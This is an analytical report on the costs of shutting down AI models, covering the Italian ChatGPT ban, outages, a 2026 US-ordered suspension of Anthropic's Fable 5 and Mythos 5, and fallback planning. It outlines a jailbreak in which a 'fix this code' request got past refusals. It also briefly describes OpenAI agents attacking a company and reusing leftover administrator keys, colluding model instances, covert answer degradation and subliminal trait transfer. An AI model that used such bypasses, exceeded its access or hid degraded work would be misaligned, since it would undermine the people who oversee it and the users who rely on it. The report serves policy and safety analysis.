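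Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The companies whose work ChatGPT could most affect lost about 9% of their value during the ban, and smaller and newer ones lost more. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

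Much of the 9% loss in these companies' value is probably not the cost of the four-week ChatGPT ban itself. Even a company that earned nothing for four weeks would lose only about 8% of one year's profits, and its share price depends on many years of profits. The shares of exposed companies also did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have worried about future regulation. A shutdown could cause a similar loss of trust if customers expect another one.

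The Italian ban was also easier to get around than a real shutdown would be. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. A VPN wouldn't help if the developer stopped the model everywhere. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, though Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many switched to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were available too, but Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had reached Europe, and Bertomeu and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023. Italians therefore probably had fewer alternatives than Kreitmeir and Raschky assumed.

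ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and few companies had built it deeply into their work. Losing a leading model today would probably be more disruptive, although there are many more models to switch to.

### Outages of a few hours

Unexpected ChatGPT outages give researchers another way to see who relies on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied US stock trading during eight major outages. These occurred between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level during the outages.

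The fall in trading began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place trades. The effect was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among amateurs. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that amateurs' trading volume fell by 5.6% during unexpected outages.

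Chong compares the 10% with earlier research on power cuts, which found that trading fell by 3–7% on the first full day. The higher figure for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean it is more vital than electricity, because those power cuts affected only 0.5% of US customers, while a ChatGPT outage can affect all its users.

A fall in trading does not necessarily harm investors, since someone who buys shares at three o'clock instead of one o'clock may be no worse off. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that share prices absorb new information more slowly during outages, which is some evidence of harm to the market as a whole. But avoiding an afternoon of slower price adjustment would not justify keeping a dangerous model running.

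People are also used to short outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that the number of incidents involving generative AI services at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 launched in March 2023. Some users still find outages hard. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a study of Reddit discussions about a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes emotional as well as practical reliance. People who post about an outage are probably more upset than those who don't, so the discussions are a poor guide to how the average user reacts.

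### From hours to weeks

A 24-hour shutdown can cost more than 12 times as much as a two-hour outage. People usually catch up on two hours of postponed work by the evening, but a longer stop can create a backlog that lasts for weeks.

Suppose an insurance office receives 100 claims each working day. It can process 120 a day with an AI model and 70 without one. The table compares shutting the model down for one working day with shutting it down for 20.

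| | One-day shutdown | 20-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed claims when the model returns | 30 | 600 |
| Time needed to clear them | 1.5 days | 30 days |
| Total waiting, added up over all claims | 37.5 days | 15,000 days |

The longer shutdown lasts 20 times as long but causes 400 times as much waiting, because the backlog is larger and takes longer to clear. Scaling up the waiting from a one-day outage in proportion to its length would therefore give a far too low estimate for a month's shutdown.

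Extrapolating from a short outage can also overstate the cost of a long one. After a week, the office might hire temporary staff or switch to a different model, and the backlog would stop growing. People don't bother to do this in a short outage because the service will probably be back before they finish. Short outages are therefore good evidence of who uses a model and how quickly they notice its absence, but they show little about the cost of a stop that lasts for weeks. Italy's four-week ban is more useful for that, though it was still too short to show what happens when people start losing customers or leaving their jobs.

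### How quickly users adapt

If users can switch to another model, a shutdown may do much less harm than the number of users suggests. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when a US government directive led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

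The developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day, and most moved to Opus 4.8. They did not slow down, proposing an average of 5.0 code changes each per day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Hua also found that the share of proposed changes that became part of a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3.

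This is good evidence that a suspension of a few weeks does little harm to developers who can fall back on a slightly weaker model. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, and nobody had had time to reorganize a company around it or lose the skills to work without it. Opus 4.8 also remained available, so this case doesn't show what would happen if a shutdown removed both models.

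The measure of success was also fairly easy to meet. In a sample of about 2,000 proposed changes, the developers themselves had approved 95% of those that were merged, so slightly worse code might have been merged just as easily. The developers might also have worked longer hours to produce the same amount, which the data would not show.

After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of these developers' changes named it, down from 82% before the suspension. The developers may have lost trust in Anthropic, or they may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. But some decline was likely anyway, because Hua selected developers who had tried Fable 5 in its first three days, when many were probably experimenting with it.

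Adapting to a shutdown is easier when people still do much of the work themselves. Hua cites a December 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which more than half said they could fully hand over only 0–20% of their work to Claude. The survey is a year old, and people probably hand over more now.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Staff who used an AI assistant worked faster, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by about 5 percentage points from 35%. But customers were no less likely to come back with the problem within three days. If the assistant were shut down, customers would wait longer and more of them would be dissatisfied, but the staff could probably still solve the same problems. A company that had replaced those staff with the AI would find it much harder to adapt.

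Users also need the alternatives to be working. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that single outages are common but simultaneous ones are unusual. OpenAI fixed a routing error after about 34 minutes, though ChatGPT had further problems later. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours after a failure at a Memphis data centre, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

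A company that planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude in an emergency could have found both unavailable that morning. A deliberate shutdown might cause the same problem if millions of users moved to a rival without enough chips to serve them. Users are therefore most likely to adapt quickly when a similar model has spare capacity, their work can wait a day or two, and someone can tell whether the replacement is doing it properly.

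### Jaguar Land Rover shuts down its own systems

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the computer systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). On September 2, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had limited the damage by "proactively shutting down our systems". This was an ordinary cyberattack rather than an AI incident, but it is a useful example of a deliberate shutdown because the costs were large and have been estimated.

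JLR could shut its systems down quickly but needed weeks to restore them. Its UK factories stopped for five weeks from September 1. On September 23, the company extended the pause until October 1, partly to give suppliers and staff a clear date. Two days later, it had restored parts of its systems and was working through a backlog of supplier payments. The warehouse that supplies dealers with parts to repair customers' cars was only then returning to full operation.

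The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyberattacks, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) would cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). Its range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The cost could be higher if the attack affected the systems that run the factories' machinery (Wells, 2025). The estimate assumes that JLR would return to full production by early January 2026 (*Jaguar Land Rover hack causes an estimated £1.9 bln hit to UK*, 2025).

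The Centre's £1.9 billion figure also includes the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. JLR would have had to pay for much of this even without a shutdown. Most of the loss came from cars that the factories did not make, BusinessCloud reports. The factories lost that production because the systems were off, but the attackers might have disabled the systems if JLR had left them running.

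The published estimate of £1.9 billion covers the whole event, so it is not the cost of JLR's precautionary shutdown. It also doesn't show whether the shutdown saved money, which depends on what the attack would have cost without it. If the attack would have cost £1 billion, the shutdown added £0.9 billion. If it would have cost £3 billion, the shutdown saved £1.1 billion.

More than 5,000 other organisations were affected, and JLR bore only a little over half of the loss, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). A small firm that makes door handles for JLR had no say in the shutdown and could not easily sell them to anyone else. Similarly, an AI developer that counted only its own and its customers' losses would miss those of its customers' suppliers.

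The cost of JLR's shutdown can't be used as an estimate for shutting down an AI model. JLR shut down the systems it used for basic tasks such as invoicing, whereas most companies could still send invoices without an AI model if they have kept their older software. But JLR is only one company, and a popular model may have many thousands of business customers in every industry.

### Where a sudden stop could injure people

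The studies of Italy, the outages and Fable 5 measured code, trades and share prices, not injuries, so they are mostly evidence about inconvenience and lost money. Whether a shutdown could seriously harm someone depends more on the task than on the industry, as the examples below show.

| Field | Loss would mainly inconvenience people | Loss could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Drafting appointment letters | Checking drug doses that nobody else checks |
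| Finance | Summarising company news | Blocking transfers to swindlers |
| Software | Proposing a new colour scheme | Repairing a fault in an ambulance dispatch system |
| Network defence | Sorting alerts that are mostly harmless | Cutting off an intruder in a hospital's network |
| Education | Explaining algebra | Flagging a message from a suicidal student |

AI is already common in software development. By the end of March 2026, a public dataset that Hua uses contained about 7.7 million proposed code changes from six AI programming agents. Probably few of these were urgent. In finance, the outage studies suggest that investors used ChatGPT mainly as a research assistant in 2023. Fraud screening is more urgent, because a transfer can become impossible to recover within minutes. In network defence, a shutdown would do limited harm for now if companies follow the NCSC's view that autonomous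 AI defence is not yet reliable enough to depend on.

Hospitals probably have the most to lose. Suppose doctors in the hospitals using a model make 200 dangerous dosing mistakes a day, and pharmacists miss two with the model's help and ten without it. A three-day shutdown would let through 24 extra mistakes. The hospitals can write delayed letters after the model returns, but they cannot undo an overdose. Adapting quickly also helps less here, because much of the harm could happen on the first night.

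How dangerous it is to shut down a dosing model depends on the hospital's other checks. If a pharmacist still checks every dose and older software flags the worst errors, losing the model may only slow the work. At a hospital that has removed those checks, the same shutdown can be life-threatening.

The developer often cannot tell one hospital from another. It may see a request that mentions a drug and a weight without knowing whether the request comes from a nurse treating a patient or a student revising for an exam. If a hospital buys its software from another company, the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The hospital is better placed than the developer to work out which of its tasks cannot wait.

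## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using them because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Fable 5 had been public for three days. It returned on July 1 with a new filter against the jailbreak.

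Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing. The programme had grown to 150 partners by June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Nobody has publicly described an attack that used the jailbreak, and people still disagree about whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed to be suspended. By contrast, OpenAI stopped its agents in July after they had attacked another company.

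### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. On Thursday night, Amazon shared with administration officials a report that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that day in which the government failed to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source instead describes a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal letter came at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

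The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It did not explicitly order a shutdown, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, seems to have understood that one would follow. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on a call that evening that the company could not keep the model available under these terms, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the blogger thezvi.

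On June 26 the government exempted trusted US partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not those on Fable 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

| Who could use what | June 9–12 | June 12–26 | June 26–30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | Yes | No | No | Yes, first on Anthropic's own services |
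| Mythos 5, for approved US organisations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5, for testers and partners abroad | Yes | No | No | Not at first |
| Opus 4.8 and older Claude models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in the first step. Organisations abroad waited longer. The UK's AISI, which lost access while evaluating the models, was running Mythos 5 again by late July.

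### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies.

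It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill to extend export law to remote access was still before Congress.

The government also has a reasonable argument. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model has the kind of civilian and military uses they exist to regulate. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

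A rule based on nationality was also poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the technique. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, adds that an American could have legally passed the model's answers to a foreigner. The order stopped people from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not comply without cutting off everyone.

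### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's report is not public, but Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source programs with known flaws and wrote new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they then asked it to "fix this code".

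A repair can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. Someone could ask the model to repair another company's program, compare the two versions and attack the original where they differ. The researchers also used several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic describes one output as code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may well be the same kind of script, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

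The government took the bypass seriously because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. When Anthropic introduced an earlier Mythos model in April, it described the model as too dangerous to release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also rejected the idea that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

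Anthropic considers the bypass narrow. In its tests, many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

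Anthropic is an interested party because it wanted its product back on sale and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Moussouris reached a similar view, but Anthropic chose her to read the report, though she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the controls by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but Moussouris notes that her fellow signatories had not read the report.

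Anthropic's test results, even if correct, do not fully answer the government's concern. A reader commenting on *The Once and Future Fable 2* argues that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse even harmless-looking security questions, so any bypass means its safeguards failed. Weaker models could solve these problems, so the problems were easy, but the results don't show whether the same bypass could also get Fable 5 to solve hard ones.

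thezvi suggests a fairly simple test of how much the jailbreak adds. Testers would choose real software with an unfixed flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would then try to attack the software using Fable 5 and the "fix this code" trick. If they do no better than people using the weaker models, the jailbreak adds little. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe an experiment of this kind.

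The government has not published its evidence either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown, unless CAISI tested them only after the shutdown.

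### What attackers could have used instead

Attackers could have used many other models to do what Amazon demonstrated. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that found the same flaws. A programming version of it came out the same week under a permissive licence, beyond the reach of a US order.

There would have been fewer substitutes if the jailbreak could unlock everything Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, but its lead may have been short. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, cites a simulated cyberattack that the earlier Mythos Preview completed in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten tries are too few to say which model is better, and Mythos 5 is newer than the Mythos model tested. Krikorian opposed the order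 but accepts that export controls can buy time.

The suspension seems to have been partly meant to buy time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own defences were stronger, perhaps within a few weeks. This would be a good reason for a temporary suspension if agencies used those weeks to repair their systems, but there appears to be no public account of what they repaired. The reported terms for lifting the controls were about Anthropic's conduct, not the government's defences. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

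The suspension of Mythos 5 is harder to justify than that of Fable 5. The jailbreak let Fable 5 users do a little of what Mythos 5 partners already had permission to do, so taking Mythos 5 from those partners did nothing to stop the jailbreak. Officials may instead have feared that access would leak through partners. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic denies that officials raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and according to thezvi, later reporting traced the suspicion to a brief incident weeks earlier. A fear of leaks would explain the suspension, but not why the government let over 100 organisations use the model again two weeks later.

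Critics also objected that the order singled out Anthropic. R Street noted that GPT-5.5 could do the same things and faced no controls. An official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos. By June 26, OpenAI had also limited the release of its newest models to a small group at the government's request, so the government was worried about OpenAI's models too. But those models had not yet reached the public, and delaying a release disrupts far less than withdrawing a product people already use.

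### How long a precaution should last

The action on June 12 is easier to justify than what followed. Officials had a report from a serious technology company about a model that had been public for three days, and they could not be sure how far the bypass went. Pausing Fable 5 for a weekend would have inconvenienced most users only slightly. Even thezvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, believes Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards, mainly because he thinks refusing the White House was unwise.

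A pause gives officials time to check whether the danger is real, and the first checks in this case were quick. By Friday evening, Anthropic had found that GPT-5.5 could match the abilities described in the report. Government testers could have given the same code to several public models over the weekend to check this. Testing whether the technique worked on harder problems might have taken a week or two. The controls lasted 18 days, and the government has not said what it learned in that time.

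Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the main failure was the lack of a trusted way to check such claims. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and its private report led to the shutdown without any published independent review. Rasser doesn't assume the government was wrong about the danger. He proposes graded responses, in which a narrow jailbreak could lead to a patch and closer monitoring, while an acute threat would still lead to an emergency order.

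Some members of Congress defended the government's aim but worried about the effects of its order. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a national security issue. He also warned against putting the people who defend critical infrastructure at a disadvantage, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

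### What customers and defenders lost

Anthropic's customers had no notice of the suspension. The company described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure probably includes everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, as the developers in Hua's study did without slowing down.

The best-documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Legion sued the government on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

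Press accounts of the suit give no dollar figure for Legion's losses. "Existential" is hard to take literally, since Legion had existed without Fable 5 until two weeks earlier and could still use Anthropic's older models. A company seeking an urgent court order also has good reason to call its losses irreparable. Legion argued more convincingly that rivals could pull ahead during the suspension, though American rivals had lost Fable 5 too. Legion dropped the suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never decided whether the order was legal.

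Security teams probably lost more from the suspension of Mythos 5 than from the suspension of Fable 5. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Fable 5 refused so many basic security tasks that it became a joke among security workers on the day of its release. Mythos 5 was meant for defence, and the approved US organisations went without it for two weeks.

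The best figures on what was lost in the suspension come from the earlier Mythos Preview. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found with it in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97, or about 6%. Attackers could not readily use most of these bugs.

These figures suggest that the two-week suspension did limited harm, because the projects already had about 1,500 reported bugs waiting for repair. Finding another hundred would not have helped much until someone had time to fix them. The loss would be greater for a team that used the model to write and test repairs, or that needed it during an attack. There appears to be no published estimate of how many repairs the suspension delayed, or of any break-in it allowed.

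Allied countries lost access too, and Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals had been testing the model. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, argues that allies now have reason to see depending on American AI as risky. Alex Stamos, who organised the security leaders' letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. Nobody seems to have counted these contracts, so it is unclear how much trust was lost.

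### The new classifier

Anthropic fixed the reported bypass by training a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

That figure applies only to this technique, and an attacker can reword the request or try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and many similar attempts from one account would be easy to notice.

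The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement does not give the rate, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts to use the jailbreak. If the new classifier stops 99 of those attempts but wrongly blocks one more harmless request in every 200, it blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests a day.

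Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, because debugging is everyday defensive work. Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place, which limits the harm to each user. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and demonstrate the same attack, so an attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers got can probably still get it. The classifier therefore makes people safer only if the trick could have got something more dangerous from Fable 5.

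Anthropic could have added the classifier without a shutdown, because classifiers are separate from the model's weights and Anthropic updates them as it learns about new jailbreaks. The technique would have kept working while the new classifier was being trained, but Anthropic could have covered this gap by sending all of Fable 5's coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a week or two. This would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5, and Mythos 5 could have stayed on for its approved users.

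It could also have searched its records for people who had already used the technique, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The search might not have identified many attackers, though, since a malicious request to fix code looks much like an honest one.

The government's pressure probably sped up the fix. On June 12, Anthropic was arguing that the bypass was minor and that other models could do the same, so it had little reason to make Fable 5 refuse more honest requests. A credible threat of a shutdown might have been enough to get the fix, especially with a deadline of several days instead of 90 minutes.

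The shutdown may have slowed the repair. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and Rozenshtein had warned that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed for it. The foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but the June 26 exemption did not cover Fable 5, the model that needed the fix. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the date the classifier was ready, so it is unclear how much of the 18 days was spent building it and how much negotiating.

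## Fallback systems that make shutdown cheaper

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but they had no notice and had to make the change themselves. To set up a fallback system, the developer and the customer decide what will take over each important use of a model if it stops, and they test the switch before they need it. The fallback could be ordinary software, human staff or a weaker model that they have more reason to trust.

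Hospitals already have fallback generators that take over in a power cut. But a power cut is normally an accident, whereas a developer may stop a model deliberately. A deliberate stop is easier in some ways, because the developer can get the fallback running first. However, attackers might trick the developer into stopping a model that works well.

The right fallback is also less obvious for an AI model than for a power cut. A generator produces the same electricity as the grid, but a weaker model makes more mistakes, ordinary software may do only part of the job, and people are slower. The best choice also depends on why the model had to stop. If criminals are misusing the newest model's hacking ability, an older model may be a good fallback, but not if both models deceive their users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reducing the disruption from a shutdown as a technical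 problem that still needs work. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit AI's role than to rely on a fallback.

### A fallback step by step

Suppose again that a developer receives a credible report that instances of its newest model guarding customers' networks are colluding. One customer is an electricity supplier.

The developer first notifies the customers who use the model for network defence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers before others, so the developer needs an up-to-date list of them. A phone call may be better than an email, because an instance of the model that can read the supplier's email might act before it loses access.

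At the same time, the developer sends these customers' requests to an older model. The supplier's software can stay the same, but the prompts may have to change because instructions that suit the newest model may work badly with the older one. If the older model can handle less text at once, the developer may have to split a day's network records into several parts, and the model could then miss an intruder who takes one small step every few hours. The developer should write and test the prompts for the older model before any emergency.

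The older model should also start without the notes, passwords and scheduled jobs that the suspect instances left behind. At OpenAI in July, new agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left.

The supplier then calls in security staff to check the older model's work, and the developer makes its jailbreak detection more sensitive, which causes more false alarms. If the problem might extend beyond network defence, the developer can also send other customers' requests to the older model.

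The developer restores the newest model only after stopping the threat, finding its cause and fixing it. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high standard for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum uptime could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early, and suggest adding exceptions for emergencies.

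### A small working version

Anthropic already does something like this for single requests. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 takes over. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how this works for companies that build Claude into their own software. If the classifier blocks Fable 5 partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continues from where Fable 5 stopped. If several agents are working together, only the blocked one switches to Opus 4.8.

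The switch to the fallback is easy to set up incorrectly. A company has to ask for it in every request, and can forget to include it in those sent by a "retry" button. In June, automatic switching was also unavailable on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, so customers there had to handle the switch in their own software. It is on by default in Anthropic's own apps.

Users need to know when a switch happens so they can add their own checks. At launch, Anthropic's policy was to make Fable 5 less effective at some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after an outcry, the company apologised and said it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8.

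OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system, which rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Honest users could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity.

These systems show that developers can pass work from one model to another within a conversation. They are weaker evidence about shutdowns, because they move a small share of requests while the stronger model keeps running. Anthropic's switch also responds to a blocked request, so it might not work if Fable 5 were off, even for customers who have set it up.

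### The older model may share the fault

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. However, the study measured wrong exam answers rather than collusion, and the models it tested are now old.

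A fault might also pass from one model to another in training. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told one model to love cats and had it generate number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences sometimes developed the same preference, even though they contained no reference to cats. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that this can happen even between models of different sizes and designs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to one method of further training. If the effect is general, training a new model on an older one's outputs could leave both with the same hidden fault.

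A fallback model from another company won't necessarily behave better. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents doing business by email sent messages that the researchers judged misaligned. The averages for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all between 11% and 15%, but individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. An older version of a model may therefore be much better or much worse than its successor. Some models sent very few emails, so their exact rates are unreliable.

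To find a shared fault beforehand, the developer could stage the same 100 break-ins for both models. If the newest model misses 10 and the older one misses 20, chance alone would lead them to miss about two of the same break-ins. If they miss nine of the same ones, they probably share a weakness, though those nine may just be harder to spot. The developer should also test whether each model would join an attack or hide one when given the chance. A pass would be encouraging, but the model might behave differently outside the test.

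### Too little capacity

Around 2001, a fallback took down Amazon's whole shopping site. According to Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the site showed delivery times from a cache on each web server. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the site went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

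An older AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests a minute and can handle 150,000, while the newest model receives 400,000. If the newest model were shut down, the older one would receive 500,000 and fail to answer 70% of them. The developer could load the older model onto the newest model's chips, but this takes time. Until then, the older model should answer urgent requests first. If these make up 5% of the newest model's requests, they come to 20,000 a minute, which the older model can easily handle.

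Bricken and colleagues note that Anthropic's switch can already fail this way. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the user gets a refusal.

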